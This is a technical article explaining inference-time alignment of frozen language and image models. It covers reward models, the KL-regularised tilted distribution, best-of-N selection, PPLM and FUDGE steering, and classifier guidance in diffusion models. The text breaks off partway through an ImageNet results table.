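# Inference-time alignment of language models and its influence on diffusion models

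## Frozen models, rewards and the distribution that alignment aims at

Inference-time alignment, also called test-time alignment, is a group of methods for getting better outputs from a trained generative model without changing the model. A generative model is a neural network that produces text, images or other data resembling its training examples. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are often billions of numbers. Developers usually bring a model closer to what people want by training it further, which changes the weights. Inference-time alignment leaves the weights frozen and intervenes while the model generates, for instance by discarding weak candidates or shifting the probabilities of the next step. The frozen model is called the base model, and a numerical score called the reward defines which outputs count as better.

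Researchers have built inference-time alignment methods for language models, which produce text, and for diffusion models, which mostly produce images and video. The two literatures share a lot of notation, but some of what they share is older than both, so the overlap alone doesn't show that one influenced the other. Telling influence from common sources takes some knowledge of how each kind of model generates its output and what target the methods have in common.

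### Text, one token at a time

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the answer so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it draws a special end-of-text token. The probability of a whole answer is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. In this section, x is the prompt, y is the answer and p(y | x) is this product under the base model.

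Because the vocabulary is finite, a program can inspect and reweight every possible next token. An unfinished answer is harder to work with because the network does not directly predict how it will end.

### Images, one denoising step at a time

A diffusion model generates by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the recipe that made the approach competitive for images. They take a training image x₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

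xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so xₜ runs from a nearly clean image to nearly pure noise. The network takes xₜ and t as input and learns to predict ε. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards, through 1,000 denoising steps in their experiments. At each step, the network's output determines the centre of a bell-shaped distribution over slightly cleaner images, and the program samples from it by adding a little fresh noise to that centre. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt.

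A noise prediction ε̂ immediately gives an estimate of the finished image, because one can solve the mixing equation for x₀:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

This is the predicted clean sample. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that training the network to minimise its squared error on the noise also minimises the squared error of x̂₀. The estimate that minimises this error is an average over all the clean images that could lie behind xₜ. The average is blurry early in the process, when very many images are possible, and becomes sharp as few remain. Even so, it provides a preview of the end result at every step without extra computation, and language models have no equivalent.

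Many current image generators are flow models, a close relative. For them the usual mixture is a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε, with t running from 1 (noise) down to 0 (image). The network predicts the velocity v, which is the average of ε − x₀ over the clean images and noises compatible with xₜ. To move from noise level t to a lower level s, the program computes

xₛ = xₜ − (t − s) · v

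and the predicted clean sample is xₜ − t · v. A step from t = 0.5 to s = 0.45 thus carries the image a tenth of the way towards its predicted clean sample, after which the network makes a new prediction. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX work this way for images, and Wan for video; Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use all three. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) sets out the conversions between velocity, predicted clean sample and score for general noise schedules. The score here is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat the denoising, score and velocity accounts as three descriptions of one process, and a method stated for one usually carries over to the others.

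The flow step above adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the whole image. Leaving out the noise is a choice of sampler. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) gives a family of noisy samplers for the same trained flow model, all with the same distribution of images at every noise level.

Ho and colleagues noticed that diffusion sampling resembles text generation. They described it as a kind of progressive decoding, similar to producing data piece by piece but in a much more general order. Unlike a language model, which never revises a token it has emitted, a diffusion model changes the whole picture at every denoising step.

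### Rewards and reward models

A reward function takes a finished output and returns a number. Sometimes an ordinary program can do this, for example by checking the answer to a sum. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes protein designers who use physics simulations of how tightly a molecule binds. No such program exists for helpfulness or beauty, so developers train a network, the reward model, to imitate human judgement. Papers on image generation often call this model a verifier.

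Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard recipe. Developers sample two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They then assume that the choice follows the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

Under this formula, people prefer each of two answers 50% of the time if their rewards are equal. If one answer's reward is higher by one point, people prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by two points, 88%. The reward model is often a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would not change the predicted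 preferences.

A reward model only roughly approximates what people want. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) reports that pairs of annotators agreed 68% of the time in one influential project and 72% in another. A method that optimises a reward model hard enough will eventually exploit its errors, a failure known as over-optimisation.

### The objective and its solution

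Korbak and colleagues explain that maximizing expected reward goes wrong even with a flawless reward, because the best policy under that goal puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Models trained this way start to collapse in this way, and their text becomes less fluent and less varied.

The remedy is to charge for distance from the base model. The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). For a candidate distribution π and the base distribution p it is

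KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / p(y))

with the sum running over all answers y. It is zero when the two distributions agree, grows as π favours answers that p makes rare, and becomes infinite if π produces something p never would. The objective is then

J(π) = expected reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ p)

where β, the regularisation strength, is the price of distance. A large β keeps the result close to the base model.

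This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution q by multiplying each base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ p(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = β · log(q/p) + β · log Z. Put that expression for r into the objective, and the terms containing p cancel:

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ q)

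The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, since KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals q. So q is the only best distribution. It is the tilted distribution, and most methods in this field are designed to draw samples from it.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The base model mostly gives the worst answer, and its expected reward is 0.5. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the base probabilities by these gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 2.154. Dividing by Z gives the tilted probabilities 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The table compares this distribution with other choices, and its last column gives each row's score under the β = 1 objective.

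| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from base | Reward − KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tilted, β = 2 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Tilted, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Tilted, β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Always C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The first gains in reward require less KL than the last ones. Going from the base model to β = 1 raises reward by 0.56 and KL by 0.30, while going from β = 0.5 to always answering C raises reward by 0.41 and KL by 1.24.

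*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective to work in optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. Korbak and colleagues note that Jaques and colleagues used it to fine-tune language models in 2017, two years before Ziegler and colleagues made it part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the now standard procedure of training a reward model and then training the language model against it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues introduce the tilted distribution as the goal of RLHF and write that it inspired the fine-tuning of diffusion models on human preferences. They add that most of that diffusion work had largely ignored the base model and pursued only the reward.

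### Why leave the weights alone

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilted distribution q as the result of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. This is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights until its distribution is close to q. Another option is to leave the base model unchanged and change the generation procedure to sample from q or a distribution close to it. The crudest version, best-of-N, draws several complete answers and returns the one with the highest reward.

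One reason to keep the model frozen is that rewards change. A user may want shorter answers today and a different trade-off between safety and helpfulness tomorrow. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, observe that methods which update the weights are efficient once training is over but leave little room to reconfigure the reward. The person doing the steering may also have no access to the weights if a company offers its model only through an interface, although some steering methods still need that interface to reveal token probabilities. Freezing the model also avoids repeated training. Xie and colleagues complain that image developers must repeat the alignment run, at the full size of the model, for every new checkpoint and every reward. But steering adds computation to every output, and Xie and colleagues concede that a busy service with one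 fixed reward might do better to train the steered behaviour into the model.

### From a reward at the end to a rule for each step

The formula for q applies to finished outputs, but models generate outputs step by step. Computing Z directly would require scoring every possible answer, which is infeasible for anything longer than a few tokens. A sampler needs a way to evaluate unfinished outputs. A value function does this by estimating the reward that the finished output will get.

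One particular value function makes the steps add up exactly. Let s be an unfinished output, either a partial text or a noisy image. Its soft value is

V(s) = β · log(average of exp(reward/β) over all the ways the base model might finish s)

The soft value V equals the reward for a finished output and β · log Z before generation starts. The average weights each completion by its probability under the base model, and the exponential gives extra weight to those with higher rewards. V approaches the ordinary expected reward as β grows large, and the reward of the best possible completion as β shrinks towards zero.

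The rule for moving from s to a next state s′ is to reweight the base model's own step:

q(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) · exp((V(s′) − V(s)) / β)

These probabilities add up to 1 because averaging exp(V(s′)/β) over the next states gives exp(V(s)/β), an identity called the soft Bellman equation. When the probabilities of all the steps in a generation are multiplied together, each intermediate value appears in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the last and first values remain. The result is p(y | x) · exp((r − β · log Z)/β), which is the tilted distribution. The argument doesn't depend on what a step is, so it holds for both tokens and denoising steps.

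For example, suppose answers A and C both begin with the token "Yes" and B begins with "No". The base model opens with "Yes" 70% of the time, then produces A six times in seven and C once in seven. With β = 1, the soft value of "Yes" is log(6/7 · 1 + 1/7 · 7.39) = 0.65, and that of "No" is 1. The rule therefore lowers the probability of "Yes" from 0.70 to 0.62 and raises the probability of C after "Yes" from 0.14 to 0.55. The product 0.62 × 0.55 is 0.34, the tilted probability of C from the table.

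Mudgal and colleagues use the ordinary expected reward in place of the soft value. In this example, it rates "Yes" at only 0.29 because it gives the rare excellent ending no extra weight. The final probabilities become 0.24, 0.47 and 0.29, with a slightly lower expected reward (1.055 against 1.064) and a slightly higher KL divergence (0.304 against 0.297). Their rule is exactly optimal for a different objective, which weighs reward against KL one token at a time. They say this formulation is more restrictive than the one for whole answers.

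Uehara and colleagues name two obstacles to following the exact rule in a diffusion model. The first is that V is unknown and must be estimated. The estimate that takes the least compute applies the reward model to the predicted clean sample, but it is unreliable early in sampling, when that prediction is blurry. The second is the number of possible next states. A language-model sampler can reweight its whole vocabulary, but the next noisy image comes from a continuous range, so a diffusion sampler can only try a few candidates or follow a gradient.

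Diffusion models add a complication because their first random event is the starting noise, whereas in text the prompt is given and the first random event is the first token. The exact rule requires tilting the starting noise too, so that noises that tend to lead to good images are drawn more often. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that tilting only the later steps generally does not produce the target distribution. For fine-tuning, they solve this with a noise schedule strong enough to make the final image independent of the starting noise. In the extreme case of a noiseless sampler, tilting the later steps has no effect, because each next state already has probability 1.

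Uehara and colleagues also point out that essentially the same theorem was already known in several fields, including reinforcement learning and computational statistics, where the soft value function is called a twisting potential. The tilted distribution and the soft value function in a diffusion paper could therefore have come from a statistics textbook just as well as from work on language models, so their presence alone does not establish that language-model research influenced the paper.

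### The reward inside an aligned model

The derivation of the tilted distribution contained a line that is useful by itself:

r(x, y) = β · log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The same formula can be used to recover the reward from an aligned model and the base model it came from. Subtracting an answer's log-probability under the base model from its log-probability under the aligned model, then multiplying by β, gives the implicit reward. This is the true reward minus β · log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to a given prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons between those answers. In the three-answer example, the implicit rewards are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 minus 0.77.

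Rafailov and colleagues built their 2023 method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on this identity. DPO substitutes the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the unknown Z cancels, and trains the language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The identity is exact only if training reached the optimum. Real training stops short of that, so the implicit reward of a real pair of models describes what the aligned model learned, which may differ from what its developers meant to teach.

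The log-ratio of a full response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that each token's log-ratio equals the token's own reward, if any, plus the change in soft value it causes. In the example, the log-ratio is −0.12 for "Yes" and 1.35 for the continuation to C, which sum to 1.23. A pair of language models can therefore be used to score every token, and no value function has to be trained. Xie and colleagues give the same objective, tilted distribution and log-ratio for flow models, where an aligned image generator and its base can supply a signal at every noise level.

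## Selecting and steering text, 2019 to 2022

Researchers developed two ways of applying a reward to a frozen language model between 2019 and 2022. Best-of-N draws N complete answers independently from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Steering uses a classifier to change the next-token probabilities as the model generates text. Both methods predate the work on implicit rewards, and neither requires a separate aligned model.

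### Best-of-N for summaries and web answers

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used best-of-N on summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. It was a side experiment, a "simple alternative to reinforcement learning" that needed no further training. The researchers drew between 8 and 512 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human summaries, and kept the one that their reward model scored highest. Human labellers judged some of the selected summaries, and their judgements helped to train the next reward model. The paper's main method was reinforcement learning, which produced its best-known result. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

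They also used best-of-N, with N up to 2,048, to evaluate scoring rules, by selecting summaries with each rule and asking people to judge them. Best-of-N suits this purpose because it depends only on how a rule ranks the candidates, not on the scale of its scores. ROUGE, a standard automatic score that counts overlapping words with a reference summary, did much worse than the reward models. Human preference peaked at a smaller N under ROUGE, and at a substantially lower level.

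Stiennon and colleagues also compared best-of-N with reinforcement learning as ways of using the reward model. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the model trained by reinforcement learning had moved further from its starting point in KL divergence.

Best-of-N became the main method a year later. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web and quoting what they found. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The models first learned to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations of browsing and answering. The researchers then trained reward models on about 16,000 human comparisons and used them to select answers. They chose N for each model size to make efficient use of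 compute at generation time: 4 answers for the model with 760 million parameters, 16 for 13 billion and 64 for 175 billion. Selecting among several answers was usually worth the extra compute, but past a certain point, using a larger model was more efficient than generating more answers.

People preferred the largest model's selected answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. They preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time, a comparison that isolates the effect of selection. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model instead, the figure was only 58%, and combining the two methods was hardly better than selection alone.

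Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons why selection did better, without testing them separately. Sixty-four attempts use more computation than one. The web is also unpredictable, and a model that tries many searches can evaluate afterwards which ones found something useful. The reward model was trained mostly on answers produced by imitation and selection, so it may have been harder for selection to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. When the two methods are combined, reinforcement learning makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves selection with less to choose from.

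### How far selection moves the model

Stiennon and colleagues gave a formula for the distance between best-of-N and the base model, and it became standard:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived by using percentiles instead of rewards. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If every individual answer is very rare and no two tie, the percentile of a random answer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. All N draws fall below u with probability uᴺ, so the winner's percentile has density N · uᴺ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw from the base model. The logarithm of that ratio is log N + (N − 1) · log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/N, and substituting this gives the formula, which doesn't depend on the language model or the reward model.

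The distance grows slowly with N, from 1.2 at N = 8 to 3.2 at N = 64 and 5.2 at N = 512. Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model that ended at a distance of 18. Best-of-N would need almost 180 million samples to reach that distance, so it stays near the base model even when the user wants to move further away.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The three-answer example from the previous section shows why. Its answers A, B and C have base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. They can be represented as stretches of a line from 0 to 1, with A covering 0 to 0.6, B covering 0.6 to 0.9 and C covering 0.9 to 1. Drawing an answer is then the same as picking a point on the line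 uniformly at random, and best-of-N keeps the rightmost of N points. The formula gives the exact distance between the rightmost point's distribution and a uniform one, but a user sees only which stretch the point is in. Within C's stretch, the rightmost point is more likely to be near 1, and the formula counts this unevenness as distance even though it doesn't affect the output.

The same picture gives the exact probabilities. The winner is A only if all N points land in A's stretch, which has probability 0.6ᴺ. It is A or B if all N points land in those two stretches, which has probability 0.9ᴺ. Best-of-2 returns A with probability 0.36, B with probability 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45, and C with probability 0.19. The table shows best-of-2 and best-of-4, each followed by the tilted distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model.

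| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from base | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Tilted, β = 1.53 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.12 | – |
| Best-of-4 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Tilted, β = 0.755 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 1.26 | 0.52 | – |

The gap between the true divergence and the formula's value widens as N grows. A model that always answers C has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the base model, and best-of-N can never exceed that. At N = 64, the true divergence is 2.29, but the formula gives 3.17. Beirami and colleagues use a simpler case, a model with two equally likely outputs. The true divergence in that case never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit.

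The formula's accuracy depends on the prompt. Beirami and colleagues show that it is accurate when N times the base probability of the selected answer is far below 1, and can be badly wrong when that product is far above 1. Any particular paragraph-long answer is so improbable that the formula is nearly exact. But with Google's Gemma 9B model and prompts that have short factual answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at N of about 20. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the selected answer's base probability, which followed the true divergence closely in their numerical examples.

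The correction favours best-of-N. Researchers compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, so anyone who used the formula overstated the KL divergence at which best-of-N reaches a given reward. Beirami and colleagues note that later work by Mroueh extended the bound to models with continuous outputs, including diffusion models.

When the reward model is the judge, best-of-N beats a single draw from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time. The N candidates and the single draw make N + 1 independent answers, each equally likely to be the best, and best-of-N has N of them. Ties lower the win rate, but long answers rarely tie, so for N = 64 it is about 98%. WebGPT's human judges preferred the selected answer only 68% of the time. Some of the difference is presumably the noise in human choices that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The rest would come from the reward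 model's mistakes, which do more harm as N grows.

### How close best-of-N comes to the best possible trade-off

No method can get more expected reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence. In the table, best-of-N gets 0.02 less at N = 2 and 0.05 less at N = 4. Experimenters had noticed that best-of-N often trades off reward and KL divergence as well as far more elaborate methods, or better. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues tried to explain why in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024).

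Their argument has two parts, and the first holds for any model and any reward. If a method stays within the same KL budget as the tilted distribution and its expected reward is lower by ε, its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. A method with near-optimal reward within that budget must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of answers. For best-of-4 in the example, dividing the reward shortfall of 0.045 by β = 0.755 gives a divergence of 0.06.

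The second part shows, under strong assumptions, that best-of-N reaches nearly optimal reward. The model must draw each token independently from one fixed distribution, the reward must be a sum of separate scores for the tokens, and N must grow exponentially with the length of the answer. The reward then depends only on how often each token occurs. As answers get longer, the token frequencies of the selected answer approach those of the tilted distribution, because among all the ways of getting a rare high reward, one mix of tokens is by far the most common. Yang and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence between the best-of-N distribution and the tilted distribution, divided by the length, goes to zero.

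This result is weaker than it may sound, because the divergence per token vanishes but the total for a whole answer need not. The required N is also enormous. Even a modest budget of 0.1 per token over a 100-token answer requires e¹⁰, or about 22,000, samples. The result also assumes that the model picks each word independently, which no real language model does. The numerical checks are perhaps more reassuring. With randomly generated base models and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between best-of-N and the tilted distribution never exceeded 0.01 for any N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it stayed below 0.5.

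Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, removed the independence assumption. They showed that the same per-token result holds when the model is a Markov chain, in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones, and the reward is a sum of scores for adjacent steps. The result covers a reward that penalises repeated words, but not one that measures whether an argument is coherent over a page.

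They also show when best-of-N exactly matches the tilted distribution for a single output. Best-of-N multiplies the base density at percentile u by N · uᴺ⁻¹, or N · exp((N − 1) · log u). The tilted distribution multiplies it by exp(r/β)/Z. The two agree only if the reward r equals β · (N − 1) · log u plus a constant, so the shortfall from the maximum reward must follow an exponential distribution. Best-of-N therefore always samples from the tilted distribution with reward log u and β = 1/(N − 1).

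This helps explain the table, because the logarithm of a percentile rises steeply near the bottom and is almost flat near the top. Best-of-N is therefore good at removing bad answers but poor at telling good answers from excellent ones. Best-of-4 cuts A's probability to 0.13, compared with 0.19 under the corresponding tilted distribution, but it gives C only 0.34, compared with 0.45. If C's reward were 100 instead of 2, best-of-4 would still return it 34% of the time.

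### Steering with gradients

Steering tries to improve an answer before it exists. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, wanted GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 345 million parameters in the version they used, to write on a chosen topic or in a chosen mood. They left GPT-2 unchanged and added an attribute model, which estimates the probability p(a | x) that a text x has the attribute a. It could be very small, either a list of words on the topic or a single-layer classifier. Bayes' rule then defines the target:

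p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

This is a tilted distribution in which the reward is log p(a | x) and β is 1. To approximate it, the method alters the network's internal state. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2, stores intermediate results known as keys and values for every token it has processed, and earlier text affects later tokens only through them. Before each new token, the program does the following:

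1. It runs the network forward and computes the probability of the attribute.
2. It works backwards through the network to find how the stored keys and values should change to raise that probability, and shifts them slightly in that direction. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. It recomputes the next-token probabilities from the altered values and draws a token.

Without a constraint, the text soon turns into nonsense that scores well on the classifier. Dathathri and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty to the gradient to keep the altered next-token distribution close to the original. They also raise each of the two distributions to a power, multiply them, and sample from the normalized product.

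In automated and human evaluations, the method matched and often beat two models trained for the purpose, on both relevance to the attribute and fluency. One was CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model with about 50 built-in control codes, and the other was a GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive text. The method could also make GPT-2 less toxic by following the gradient of a toxicity classifier downwards.

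The paper used selection as well as steering. Its program could generate several steered texts and keep the one its classifier rated highest. As a baseline, the researchers ranked ordinary GPT-2 samples in the same way, which worked moderately well in some settings and poorly in others. This baseline was best-of-N with a small classifier as the reward, nine months before the summarisation paper. The researchers related it to machine translation systems that had been reranking candidates since 2016.

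The paper also took its central idea from image generation, at a time when diffusion models were not yet competitive at making images. Dathathri and colleagues credit Plug & Play Generative Networks, a 2017 method by Nguyen and colleagues that attached a classifier to an image generator and followed the classifier's gradients through the generator's internal representation.

### Steering with a classifier for unfinished text

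Gradients require access to the network's internals and several extra passes for every token. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, needed only the next-token probabilities. The name stands for Future Discriminators for Generation, and the method applies Bayes' rule to one token at a time:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far + next token)

Yang and Klein steer a base model with a small classifier that reads an unfinished text and predicts whether the finished text will have the desired attribute. To train the classifier, they take complete texts with known labels, cut each one off at every possible point, and give every fragment the label of the full text. During generation, the classifier scores the 200 most probable next tokens. The program multiplies each score by the base model's probability for that token, rescales the results, and draws a token.

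A perfect classifier of this kind would be a soft value function. With log p(a | x) as the reward and β = 1, the exponential of the soft value is the average of p(a | x) over all ways of finishing the text, which is the probability the classifier predicts. In the three-answer example, suppose a reader always approves of answer C, and approves of B 37% of the time and of A 14% of the time, so that each answer's log-probability of approval is its reward minus 2. The chance of approval is then 26% after the opening "Yes" and 37% after "No". Reweighting by these chances gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62, the same as under the exact rule. Yang and Klein derived the rule from Bayes' theorem and did not present it as reinforcement learning.

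In their most demanding test, GPT-2 had to complete the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. It was given the first line and had to write a second in iambic pentameter that rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. Yang and Klein trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending on 10 million texts that GPT-2 had generated, and added up their log-probabilities. FUDGE met all three conditions in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned GPT-2 and 0% for both plain GPT-2 and the Plug and Play method. Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, which reflects the narrowness of the automatic checker more than the quality of FUDGE's verse.

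One successful line, which had to rhyme with "fear", reads "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." Writing "clear" straight after "That's" would have put the rhyme on the eighth syllable, so the classifier favoured "pretty", which moved the rhyme to the tenth. Yang and Klein suspect that the Plug and Play method failed because its classifiers read GPT-2's last hidden layer, where information about metre and rhyme is hard to find. Steering with FUDGE also made the text less fluent, with its lines scoring 0.44 on an automatic test of grammar, against 0.52 for unsteered GPT-2.

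### Wasted samples and unreliable early scores

The poetry test also shows a limit of best-of-N, which can only choose among answers that the base model produces. Plain GPT-2 produced no valid couplets. If a suitable answer turns up once in a thousand draws, 64 draws contain one only 6% of the time. Yang and Klein point out that sampling and rejecting whole texts can in principle meet any target but may be highly inefficient. Even when best-of-64 succeeds, it generates 64 complete answers and discards 63, including many that went wrong in the first sentence. In WebGPT, each discarded answer also involved its own session of searching and reading. Later variants save some of this work by abandoning weak candidates early, which requires judging unfinished answers.

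Steering generates only one answer, but the result depends on how well unfinished text is scored. FUDGE cannot guarantee the attribute, since its classifier is approximate and it considers only 200 candidate tokens at each step. Errors from a wrong early estimate also persist, because the model never revises a token. Dathathri and colleagues cite earlier work in which reweighting next tokens to control text often made it less fluent and coherent.

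Topic, metre and rhyme are relatively easy to predict from partial text because a program can label any number of training texts for them, and a fragment often indicates the outcome. Overall quality is harder to predict. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored only complete summaries, so it could rank finished candidates but offered no direct guidance on the next word. These early systems therefore used best-of-N for learned human preferences and steering for simpler attributes. Mudgal and colleagues later introduced controlled decoding, which trains a value function to predict such rewards from partial answers.

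## Reward guidance in diffusion models, 2021 to 2023

By mid-2021, image generation had counterparts to both selection and steering. Their developers drew mainly on earlier image generators and statistics, which limits how much of the later work on diffusion alignment can have come from language models.

### Reranking images with CLIP

In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues introduced OpenAI's first DALL·E model and used best-of-N to pick its images. They generated 512 images for each caption and ranked them with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Standard measures of image quality improved as N rose to 32, with diminishing returns after that. In a human evaluation against an earlier model, DF-GAN, DALL·E's image won the vote for better matching the caption 93% of the time. Each DALL·E image was the best of 512, so this result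 doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the model and how much from the selection.

DALL·E was a 12-billion-parameter transformer, not a diffusion model, and it generated an image as a sequence of 1,024 tokens, much as a language model generates text. Even so, its reranking came from earlier work on images, not from the work on summaries. Ramesh and colleagues credit Razavi and colleagues, who used a classifier to filter the output of another image generator in 2019, a year before OpenAI's summarisation paper. They also list *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, the 2017 image paper behind the first gradient steering of GPT-2, among their predecessors.

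*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) cites DALL·E and describes Google's Parti model, which also generated tokens and reranked its images. Reranking works unchanged on diffusion models because it needs only finished images. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) applied it to the diffusion model SD-XL and reported that picking the best of three images could produce better results than the stronger DALL·E 3.

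### Classifier guidance

Steering developed differently in diffusion models. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) wanted to match generative adversarial networks (GANs), then the leading image generators. GANs could trade some variety for better individual images, but diffusion models had no good way to do this, so Dhariwal and Nichol steered the model with a classifier.

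Let c be the desired label, such as "corgi". Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the next, slightly cleaner image:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ∝ p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) · p(c | xₜ₋₁)

FUDGE applied the same rule to tokens, one candidate at a time. The next image comes from a continuous range, so Dhariwal and Nichol can't score each candidate and use a gradient instead. The base model's step is a bell curve with mean μ and variance Σ. Over one short step, log p(c | x) is nearly a straight line whose slope is its gradient, g. Multiplying a bell curve by the exponential of a straight line only moves its centre, so the guided step is another bell curve with the same variance and mean μ + Σ · g.

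This derivation fails for noiseless samplers, whose steps have no spread to reweight. For those, Dhariwal and Nichol correct the score, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and then the gradient gives

∇ log p(xₜ | c) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

The term log p(c) is missing because it does not depend on the image, so its gradient is zero. The base model provides the first term on the right, and the classifier provides the second. The first term is the score, which equals −ε̂ / √(1 − aₜ), where ε̂ is the predicted noise. In practice, the program subtracts √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(c | xₜ) from the predicted noise and then runs the usual sampler.

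The classifier has to work on noisy images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained it on images noised in the same way as the diffusion model's training images. Each noisy image keeps the label of the clean image it was made from, just as FUDGE's text fragments keep the label of the full text. A perfect classifier would again give the soft value function for the reward log p(c | x₀) with β = 1.

With β = 1, however, the method worked poorly on a model trained without labels. The classifier gave the finished images about a 50% probability of belonging to the right class, but they didn't look like members of that class. Multiplying the gradient by a scale s of 10 fixed this. The table shows results on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels. FID measures how far the generated images as a group are from real ones, and lower is better. Precision measures how realistic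 individual images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated ones cover.

| Base model | Scale s | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels | no guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
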